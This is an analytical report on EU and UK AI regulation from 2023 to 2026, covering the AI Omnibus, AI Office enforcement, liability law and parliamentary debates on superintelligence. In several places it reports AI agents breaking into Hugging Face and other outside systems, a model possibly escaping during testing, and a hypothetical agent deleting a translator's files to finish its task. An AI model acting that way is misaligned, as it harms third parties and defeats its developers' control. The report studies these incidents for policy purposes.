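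Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would have started some months after it found that standards were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. MEPs replaced this with fixed dates and added a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Grok, the chatbot built into Musk's social network X, had produced large numbers of such images around the start of 2026, and the Commission had opened an investigation that January.

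Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. Negotiators were in a hurry because the high-risk rules would take effect on 2 August 2026 unless an amendment was in force by then, and they reached a deal in May. In the final vote, on 16 June, support fell to 423 votes, with 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to the official summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council approved the amendment on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

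Votes against rose by only 12 from March, so few of the supporters lost since then seem to have become opponents. MEPs also had a single vote on the whole package, so those who wanted the ban but disliked the delay could not clearly register both views.

The two co-rapporteurs presented the result differently in statements that the European Parliament published after the vote. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe, said that the law extended some deadlines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". He stressed the nudification ban and said he was proud that Parliament had fought for it.

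### What changed and what stayed

The table shows when the main duties start. In December 2026 all of them apply except the two groups of high-risk rules.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
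| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on nudification and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

(Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the duties for those models.)

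For some products, the delay will last much longer than the table shows. The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union's legislators also made clear that selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that starts selling its recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without checking the training data. Most software companies change their products often, which limits the exemption, but the exemption still gives them a reason to release early and avoid changes that count as significant. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if they have not been changed.

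Other changes loosened the law. Companies must now help their staff understand AI but need not ensure any particular level of understanding. AI in machinery moves to separate product rules, which the Commission must bring up to an equivalent standard by August 2028. A component that only makes a product more convenient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.

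The nudification ban is stricter in approach than most of the Act. It covers apps made for the purpose, and also general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The provider of a general system therefore can't escape the ban by saying it intended the system for something else, a defence that the Commission's 2021 proposal had made easy. Users break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as for the Act's other bans.

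Legislators kept the main rules for general-purpose models, including the threshold of 10^25 operations and the duties to test, mitigate and report. They only removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, appear by name only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify products. This is understandable because the proposal dated from November 2025 and the deadline was close, but legislators missed a chance to settle how the Act applies to agents.

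### The AI Office's powers in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models, which range from demanding information to ordering a recall. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The AI Omnibus, which Kokalari described as a pause, also considerably expanded the powers of the AI Office, the EU's central regulator. The Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

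The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the support for enforcement, including a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers over general-purpose models among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. The office needs staff and money to use these powers. Legislators required in the AI Omnibus that the office have adequate resources but left the amount to the normal budget procedure.

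The AI Office began enforcement on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, by sending its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He also said that "the AI Act is fully enforced" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), although the EU had postponed the Act's high-risk rules that summer.

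In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during its developer's tests, and Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about the law's reach. The dispute arises because the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market.

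According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU and what had changed since. Three non-profit organisations, joined by two MEPs and several researchers, urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

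### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

Fines do not compensate the people a company has harmed. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, was meant to help them claim damages. It was much more modest than the strict liability that MEPs had requested in 2020, because victims would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault, although with help on parts of the proof.

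Suppose an AI company is testing an agent and a technician carelessly leaves the test system connected to the internet. To finish its task, the agent breaks into a server and deletes the files of Ana, a self-employed translator, who loses two months' income. In a typical claim based on fault, Ana has to prove three things:

- that the company was careless
- that its carelessness led the agent to do what it did
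- that the agent's actions caused her loss.

The last may be fairly easy to prove if the server kept logs. To prove carelessness, Ana needs records that only the company holds. The link between the two is the hardest to prove. The company can argue that the agent found its own way out, that nobody told it to attack anything, and that it might have done the same on a properly isolated system. Ana would need an expert to explain the behaviour of a model that its own developers may not fully understand.

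Under the directive, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, if the company refused, presume that it had broken its duty of care. The court could also presume that the company's fault had caused the AI's behaviour, if this was reasonably likely. The company could then try to disprove the causal link.

Ana would have benefited only from the presumption about the link. The disclosure rule would not have helped her, because it covered only high-risk systems, and a general agent with no high-risk purpose is not one. For such an agent, even the presumption would have applied only if the judge found that proving the link was excessively difficult. Ana would still have had to prove that the company was careless. The directive would have improved her chances, but less than one might think from the recent debate about it.

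The EU's other liability law would not help her much either. The EU updated its product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new rules explicitly cover software, apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and do not require proof of fault. They also let courts presume a defect in technically complex cases. But they compensate people for injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, not for lost work files. The company could also argue that an agent still in testing was not yet a product on the market.

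### Withdrawal and the calls for a revival

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it did not expect an agreement, and it did so later that year. Parliament had not yet voted on a position. The announcement came within a day of JD Vance's speech in Paris, which made many people suspect a connection, but it was part of the Commission's annual work programme, which takes months to prepare. Axel Voss, the EPP member who was Parliament's rapporteur on the directive, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake.

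The incidents with AI agents revived the dispute over liability. In a plenary debate on global AI rules on 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, she wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Such an act could help Ana far more than the old directive if she no longer had to prove fault.

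Commissioner Jozef Síkela, answering for the Commission, said that it had supported the directive but that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council". He saw no prospect of an early agreement and pointed to the AI Act and the revised product liability rules (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Benifei had already answered part of this in an interview, saying that the AI Act's fines may punish a company without compensating its victims, and that victims still have trouble proving fault and causation.

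Síkela's account is plausible, because national governments are protective of their civil law and the Council had made little progress in more than two years. But it explains only why the Commission gave up in 2025. The Council's reluctance dates from before agents began breaking into other organisations' systems, and only a new proposal would show whether governments have changed their minds. MEPs can ask the Commission for one but cannot force it to make one.

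The debate split the groups that usually support von der Leyen. Kokalari said the Greens and Socialists seemed to be living on "a completely different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind. In her view, the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. Stanciuc notes that parts of the Act are not yet in force. These include the high-risk rules that Kokalari had helped to postpone.

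The split does not follow group lines exactly. Voss, who belongs to the same group as Kokalari, included liability in the international rules he proposed in the debate. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) announced the findings of a seminar in November on gaps in the laws that protect children online. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Support for the principle of liability is therefore wider than support for the old directive, but agreement on who should pay, and for what, still looks distant.

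### Weaker law or workable law

Critics can fairly say that lawmakers reduced protection while the risks grew. The EU postponed its main rules against discrimination by AI, exempted some products for longer, and dropped the only proposal written specifically to help victims of AI get compensation. In the same period, AI agents went from being in development to causing real break-ins.

Supporters of the AI Omnibus can answer that the high-risk rules would have had little practical effect without standards or authorities. They can also say that the rules for the most capable models took effect on time, with a stronger regulator. The claim that Europe dismantled its AI law is therefore wrong for those models.

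The critics are right about bias and other harms from particular uses of AI. If a recruitment tool unfairly rejects someone in 2027, that person will have less protection than legislators promised in 2024, though data protection and discrimination law will still apply. Late standards justified a delay, but not letting unchanged products stay outside the rules afterwards. The withdrawal of the liability directive was unrelated to the standards.

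In 2026, lawmakers neither weakened nor adapted the rules for frontier models. Virkkunen maintained in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute reported that Voss was dissatisfied with enforcement, including the steps companies had taken against losing control of their models. Both could be right, because the AI Office has strong powers but has so far used them mainly to ask questions. However, if its lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model in testing, better enforcement will not be enough and legislators will have to amend the Act.

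## 2023 to July 2026: the UK Parliament takes up superintelligence

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the British government chose to study the most capable AI models before deciding whether to regulate them. On 1 and 2 November 2023 Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. Their declaration is not legally binding and contains no rules for companies.

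Sunak used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which tests new models before and after their release. In the December 2025 debate on AI safety, the MP Shockat Adam recalled Sunak's view that companies should not mark their own homework (Parallel Parliament transcript). Yet the institute can test a model only if the company agrees. Neither Sunak nor his Labour successors, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, gave it a legal right of access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed this gap in November 2026.

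Members of both houses praised the institute but drew different conclusions from its work. Ministers saw the institute as a reason to wait, because they could use its research to decide when to act. Lord Tarassenko thought it too valuable to remain a unit inside a ministry, where a future government could close it overnight. In June 2026, he told peers that it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing (Hansard, 2026). Anthropic had limited the model's release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Lord Tarassenko had proposed a private member's bill to make the institute an independent body in law, but it was not drawn in the ballot.

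Ministers told Parliament in December 2025, twice in January 2026 and again in June that the institute had tested more than 30 models. By June the figure was probably out of date. In February Lord Leong, a government whip, described it as 30 tests in "the last couple of months" (Hansard, 2026). The figure is therefore weak evidence of how closely the government was watching the companies.

### Lord Holmes's bills and Labour's promise

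Three weeks after the summit, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill. According to Holmes's *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, the bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor systemic risks. Principles such as safety, fairness and transparency, which regulators now apply voluntarily, would become law. Companies would also have to be more open about their use of copyrighted work.

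The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it lapsed within weeks because Sunak called a general election. Holmes brought it back in March 2025, and Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26 Alert Sample* lists it among the bills of that session. It had not become law when the session ended in spring 2026. Holmes was mainly thinking of people AI already affects, such as job applicants, benefit claimants and artists. The authority he proposed could have warned about the most capable models, but he did not propose a power to stop companies from building them.

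Labour's promise at the 2024 election was narrower than Holmes's bill but potentially much tougher on developers. In its manifesto, the party promised "binding regulation" for companies developing the most powerful models, as Lord Clement-Jones reminded ministers in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The new government was more cautious, saying in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listing no AI bill for the session.

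The promise then faded without an announcement. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, gave evidence to the Commons science and technology committee, and two MPs gave different accounts of her position. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, said Kendall would legislate where there was a need but had not committed to an AI bill. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, said she had suggested there would be no general AI law in this Parliament. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

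In June 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Harper asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, why the government had changed its approach. She replied that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand their own sectors best. She was defending the current policy, and did not explain why Labour had promised a different one in 2024, when AI was already a general-purpose technology.

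### How ControlAI works

ControlAI began briefing British politicians individually in November 2024. Its staff write to members they have never met, ask for a meeting, explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask the member to sign a public statement. They then offer to help supporters with speeches, amendments and bills. For example, they advised the Labour MP Alex Sobel on his "kill switch" amendment of March 2026.

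*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the most detailed figures. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and won 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It already had more than 100 supporters by January. About three of its staff did the work. Of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they had a meeting, 48.5% signed, although people who accept a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who ignore the email.

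The authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and that they let ControlAI comment on their draft. Their claim that ControlAI's campaign is one of the fastest in recent British politics is only partly convincing. By their own count, the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, won the support of 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI had 93 supporters in Westminster after 16 months, split almost equally between the two houses, so roughly 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. However, the People's Pledge had the advantage of well-connected leaders and a cause that most voters already supported.

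Members who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* commit to much less than ControlAI wants. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads consider reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It does not call for a moratorium, ban or treaty, although ControlAI campaigns for a prohibition and offers members a draft bill.

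The list of supporters is therefore good evidence of cross-party demand for the law Labour promised, but poor evidence of support for stopping superintelligence. Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, is on the list, but when he spoke for the Conservatives on 8 January 2026, he asked for an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence and better global coordination, not a ban.

Hansard (2026), the record of that debate, shows the help with speeches. Twelve peers spoke besides the minister, and nine of them appear on ControlAI's list, though some may have signed later. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who had secured the debate, thanked the group for helping him prepare his speech. Baroness Cass, the eighth speaker, said she could drop some of her quotations because earlier speakers had already used them. Lord Goldsmith quoted the head of Anthropic as saying that people understand perhaps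 3% of how AI systems work, and Clement-Jones used the same figure three weeks later.

Repeated quotations are normal in a parliament where members have few staff and depend on briefings from charities, companies and unions, but they are weak evidence that many members reached the same view independently.

The AI industry had far better access to ministers than ControlAI did. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, who can raise a subject but cannot make the government act on it.

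### The debates of winter and summer

The table shows what members asked for in the main debates and what ministers answered.

| Date | Opened by | Main request | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Iqbal Mohamed, Commons | An AI bill | It would not speculate on legislation |
| 8 January 2026 | Lord Fairfax | A ban in the UK and an international ban | One bill for all AI might miss something |
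| 26 January | Lord Hunt | Talks with other countries on safety controls | It already worked with many countries |
| 29 January | Lord Hunt | An international moratorium | It was prepared to take further action, but would not say what |
| 3 February | Baroness Berger | A date for regulating superintelligence | It would legislate where necessary |
| 4 June | Lord Holmes | A single AI bill for all sectors | Existing regulators were best placed |
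| 16 July | A question in the Lords | A date for AI regulation | It would legislate where it needed to |

Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, was the only MP who spoke on 10 December to call for a ban on superintelligence. He said the ban would have to include the United States and China, and he wanted Britain to bring them together at another safety summit, because later summits had put growth first. Spencer called it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to respect international rules on AI.

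Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, said that regulating AI as a technology was like regulating the wheel instead of the car. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, agreed that the law should distinguish between a technology and its uses. The comparison works for software that does nothing until somebody builds it into a product, but less well for an AI agent, which can take steps that nobody chose. Wrigley himself said that future general AI would be "a whole new question".

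On 8 January Fairfax also asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, was more worried about dependence on American suppliers. She argued that AI would escape human control because people had built systems that nobody could inspect or stop, not because it had suddenly become clever. Her concern matters even if superintelligence is impossible, because a government that cannot switch suppliers has already lost some control.

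Near the end, Clement-Jones interrupted Leong to ask whether regulating AI by sector gave the developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong replied that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. This was more candid than the usual answer because it left open whether developers would face rules.

Peers disagreed about when superintelligence might arrive, and none of the three who gave timelines on 3 February cited a source. Leong said some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected in the next couple of years, which was more than he had said. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, replied that most experts expected it between 2040 and 2045, if at all.

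### The moratorium debate of 29 January

The Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath made the fullest case for a moratorium (Hansard, 2026). He quoted a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that society may not be mature enough for the power AI will give it. He also cited the AI Security Institute's statement that unintended behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Hunt argued that companies could not be expected to stop on their own, because each was racing to keep up with the others, but that governments might agree to stop them together, since no country would benefit from losing control of its own infrastructure or weapons. He noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

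Hunt's account of the race explains why appeals to individual companies are unlikely to work. His argument about governments is weaker, because a government may accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still believe that its own scientists would keep control of it, or that a rival's success would be worse. A treaty would need the main powers to share a belief about the danger as well as an interest in avoiding it.

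He pointed to two treaties as proof that rivals can cooperate in bad times. One was a nuclear agreement of the 1980s, presumably the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The other was the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s, which more than 98% of countries have ratified. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He said every country had signed it within two years, but it took until 2009 for all UN members to ratify it.

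These treaties show that hostile governments can agree on limits and let inspectors check them, but also how such agreements fail. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining the convention. Governments spent more than a decade negotiating that convention, which is a serious problem if superintelligence could arrive by 2030.

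The comparison is also imperfect because inspectors could count missiles and look for known chemicals, while nobody has built a superintelligence or agreed on how to recognise one in development. Companies also expect to earn a great deal from more capable AI, whereas the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals could switch to substitutes. ControlAI answers that specialised AI, for example in medicine, can provide many of the benefits. That may be true for science, but companies want general systems because one model can do so many jobs.

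Hunt's best precedent was Britain's Warnock committee, an example he credited to Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer. In the early 1980s the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead a committee on human fertilisation and embryology. It proposed banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days old, when scientists could keep one alive for only about two days. Parliament later made the limit law, and it has lasted some 40 years. This precedent answers the objection that it is too early to regulate something that does not exist. But 14 days is easy to measure, and Hunt did not propose an equally clear limit for AI. Harding herself wanted a similar commission for AI, and in June she called banning the technology "a really bad idea".

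Tarassenko said a moratorium would be "unenforceable", a view he formed after talking with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. He did not explain why in his four-minute speech. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on rules for general AI, including whether to give the AI Security Institute legal powers to test models.

Goldsmith had already suggested a way to enforce limits on 8 January. The most advanced AI needs state-of-the-art chips, which depend on a small number of lithography machines, and companies house them in enormous data centres. Governments could control who gets the chips and perhaps require emergency shutdown mechanisms. So "unenforceable" is too strong for the next few years, at least if the countries that host the data centres cooperate. Enforcement would become harder as better methods let developers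 do more with fewer chips. The astronomer Lord Rees made a related point in June, when he said that international control of nuclear weapons works because building a bomb takes large, conspicuous facilities.

Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, feared North Korea or al-Qaeda reaching superintelligence first more than he feared Western companies doing so. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though they are hard to build and hide, and he thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to conceal. He also thought whoever got there first would probably win everything. He wanted more money for checking models and research on a kill switch that Britain could share with the world.

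Markham was mostly arguing against a one-sided moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed. His example of a terrorist group was also doubtful. Such a group could steal a finished model, but it is very unlikely to build one before the leading companies do while the best models need so many chips. China, which he did not mention, would have been a better example. His argument about winning also assumes that the winner would control the system. If Hunt is right that it might not, coming first would not protect the winner.

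Markham's worry about cheating still applies to an international agreement, because a country that secretly broke a treaty would gain an advantage over the countries that obeyed it. This is a reason to insist on inspection and limits on chips, but it doesn't show that the present race is safer.

Baroness Neville-Jones, another Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president. This was probably the biggest obstacle. Her prediction soon looked less certain, because in early June 2026 Trump created a system for reviewing powerful models before release. Baroness Alexander told peers that the system was compulsory and Lord Taylor of Warwick understood it to be voluntary, but in either case it fell far short of an agreement to stop building such models.

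Ten peers spoke besides the minister. Five supported a moratorium or a prohibition. The other five thought such a measure unworkable or undesirable, though several of them wanted new rules or stronger institutions.

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said that regulators who know a sector are best placed to judge the risks of AI in it, and gave the data protection, media and financial regulators as examples. On loss of control, she pointed to the AI Security Institute, which was tracking whether models could evade human oversight and supporting £15 million of research on keeping AI controllable. She also argued that Britain would be safest if it were competitive in AI, because it mattered who built the models.

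Clement-Jones had already objected that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. That objection would be hard to answer if such a system existed. A more immediate gap in the government's approach is that Lloyd said "most" AI should be regulated where people use it but named no regulator for the rest. The institute studies those models but cannot stop their release. Her argument about competitiveness could justify investing in British companies, but that investment would give Britain no control over a model that an American company is training.

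### The human rights inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, opened an inquiry into AI regulation in July 2025. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Lord Alton, who chaired it at the time, linked the inquiry to existential risk. In posts reproduced in *Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Alton, 2025), he says he had quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on the threats from AI.

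Some of the witnesses specialised in such threats. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) lists Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who doubts that people could ever control a superintelligence, and a director of LawZero, the safety research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded. Other witnesses included executives from Google, Meta and Microsoft, three regulators, Narayan and privacy campaigners.

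The committee reported on 14 September 2026, after Sobel had replaced Alton as chair. Its main conclusions concern equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. The summary of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives examples such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that wrongly flags workers for discipline, but does not mention superintelligence. That emphasis is reasonable for a human rights committee, which had evidence of people already suffering these harms.

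Even so, the committee found the same weakness in British law as the peers who feared extinction. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that existing law applies mainly when someone deploys a system, so the user carries most of the responsibility and the designer very little. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block one that is too dangerous. The committee asked for an AI bill with duties at every stage of development and use, a single regulator with strong powers, bans on some uses, and prior approval for other high-risk systems.

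Its bill would grade AI by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, but would go further by requiring companies to get official approval before releasing some systems. Whether this helped prevent loss of control would depend on how the law defined high risk. A definition based only on harm to individuals could miss a model that is dangerous because of what it can do.

### What the government offered by July 2026

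The government's main new legislation was the regulating for growth bill, which it announced in May 2026. It would let companies test new products in "sandboxes", controlled trials in which officials relax some of the rules. Baroness Lloyd presented this as safe experimentation. Clement-Jones warned that a successful trial could lead ministers to set a law aside permanently. The bill might help a company that wants to run a ship without a crew, but it did not include the limits on superintelligence that some peers had asked for.

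Ministers acted faster on products people already used. They took powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under existing rules, and cited those powers on 20 May when an MP asked about existential risk, according to UK Parliament. In January they asked 19 regulators to publish plans for safe innovation with AI. On 16 June they told the Lords that the AI Security Institute had examined Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, before their release. They also promised £1.6 billion for British AI companies and hardware, according to UK Parliament.

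Both sides cited Mythos in the debate of 4 June. The Labour peer Lord Watson, a supporter of ControlAI, warned that a more profit-driven company might in future release such a model to the public. The Conservative peer Lord Young later said that Anthropic's decision to have Mythos tested showed companies had a commercial incentive to be careful. Watson had the better argument, because safety rules exist mainly for companies that would not take precautions without them.

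In the Lords on 16 July, a minister repeated that rules should fit each context and that the government would legislate where it needed to. A peer asked whether the new prime minister supported this approach, but the minister did not answer that part of the question (UK Parliament). Four days later Burnham made Narayan minister for AI, with a right to attend cabinet. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* quotes Narayan as saying the risks of AI "are real". Burnham's new AI taskforce had a remit to transform public services and increase growth, according to the announcement *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

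Later that month OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Baroness Berger told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that she could not believe how far she had to scroll down the news to find the story. She welcomed Narayan's promotion but still wanted the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat and put guardrails in place.

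## 2023 to 2026: national parliaments on the continent and the Council of Europe

Unlike the British Parliament, the parliaments of the 27 EU countries mostly cannot pass their own AI laws, because the AI Act already covers the subject. They can still question ministers, hold inquiries and legislate where the Act allows it. Some of their members also sit in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which in June 2026 asked governments to consider a moratorium on "super AI".

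### What EU law leaves to national parliaments

Under the AI Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. A company that complies can therefore sell the same product throughout the EU, but a national parliament is not free to add tougher tests for recruitment software, even if most voters want them.

| Matter | Who decides |
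|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | EU legislators, with the Commission as enforcer |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | EU legislators, with mostly national enforcers |
| Choice of national authorities, and penalties for most offences | National parliaments and governments, within limits set by the Act |
| Compensation for harm caused by someone's carelessness | Mostly national law |
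| Crimes such as spreading harmful deepfakes | Mostly national law |
| Whether schoolchildren may use chatbots | National law |
| AI used only for defence or national security | National law |

The Act's first recital mentions development, which suggests that none of these parliaments could ban the development of superintelligence on its own territory. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act excludes research on models that are not yet on the market. A parliament determined to pass a ban could rely on both points, and the dispute would probably end up before the EU's court.

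Some MPs have tried to influence the AI Act through their own ministers. In the Netherlands, *Motie van het lid Valize* (Valize, 2025) cited the companies that had asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act and called on the Dutch government to raise the matter in Brussels. The French, German and Italian governments, not their parliaments, made the most effective national intervention on frontier models, in a paper of November 2023.

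### Italy's AI law

Italy's parliament was the first national parliament in the EU to pass a general AI law, which does more than name authorities and set fines. Giorgia Meloni's government sent the bill to the Senate in May 2024, and the Senate gave its final approval on 17 September 2025, by 77 votes to 55 with 2 abstentions. It took effect on 10 October as Law 132 of 2025.

The Commission had examined the draft and asked for changes where it departed from the AI Act. Under an unusual clause, the final law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the Act. With that clause, Italian legislators largely gave up regulating the technology and concentrated on the people who use it.

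Under Italy's AI law, children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. Lawyers and other professionals must tell clients about the AI systems they use, and may use them only in a supporting role. Judges have to interpret the law and weigh the evidence themselves. Anyone who harms a person by spreading a deceptive deepfake of them without consent can go to prison for one to five years. The AI law also allows up to €1 billion of investment in Italian technology companies, and gives the main supervisory roles to the national cybersecurity agency and the agency for digital Italy. Both agencies answer to the government, which creates a potential conflict of interest because public offices are large users of AI.

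All this deals with known uses, and the law contains nothing on superintelligence. It does require human oversight and intervention, but mostly out of concern that a doctor or a judge might trust a machine too much.

Two less noticed provisions could matter more for advanced AI. Parliament instructed the government to write further rules within 12 months, including new crimes for failing to take safety measures when making, distributing or professionally using AI, if that failure endangers lives or state security. The government must also consider who should bear the burden of proof when someone sues over harm caused by AI. Ana, the translator who could not prove that a company had been careless with its agent, might benefit more from a change in the burden of proof than she would have from the EU directive, depending on how the decrees are worded. An Italian rule on safety measures could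 still conflict with the AI Act.

### Inquiries in Berlin, Paris, Dublin and Copenhagen

The German Bundestag reacted quickly to ChatGPT. Its technology assessment office published a study of the chatbot in April 2023 at the research committee's request, and the digital affairs committee held a public hearing on generative AI on 24 May. Six months later, the German government opposed binding rules for foundation models in Brussels.

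France has a joint office of deputies and senators that studies science and technology. In November 2024 it published *ChatGPT, et après ?*, a report whose three rapporteurs came from the far-right National Rally, the centre-right Republicans and the Socialists. One of its 18 recommendations was that France should use the Paris AI summit of February 2025 to propose worldwide governance of AI under the United Nations. The summit did not establish such governance, and the United States and Britain did not sign its non-binding declaration.

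In 2025 the two houses of the Irish parliament set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, chaired by Malcolm Byrne of Fianna Fáil. OpenAI, Google and Meta run their European business from Dublin, so Irish politicians have unusually easy access to them. But the European Commission supervises the companies' general-purpose models, so the Irish parliament can do little about the models beyond asking questions.

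In May 2025, Denmark became the first member state to pass a law naming its AI authorities. The AI Act required Denmark to name them, so passing such a law shows that a parliament is on time but not much about what its members think of the risks.

### The Dutch parliament and advanced AI

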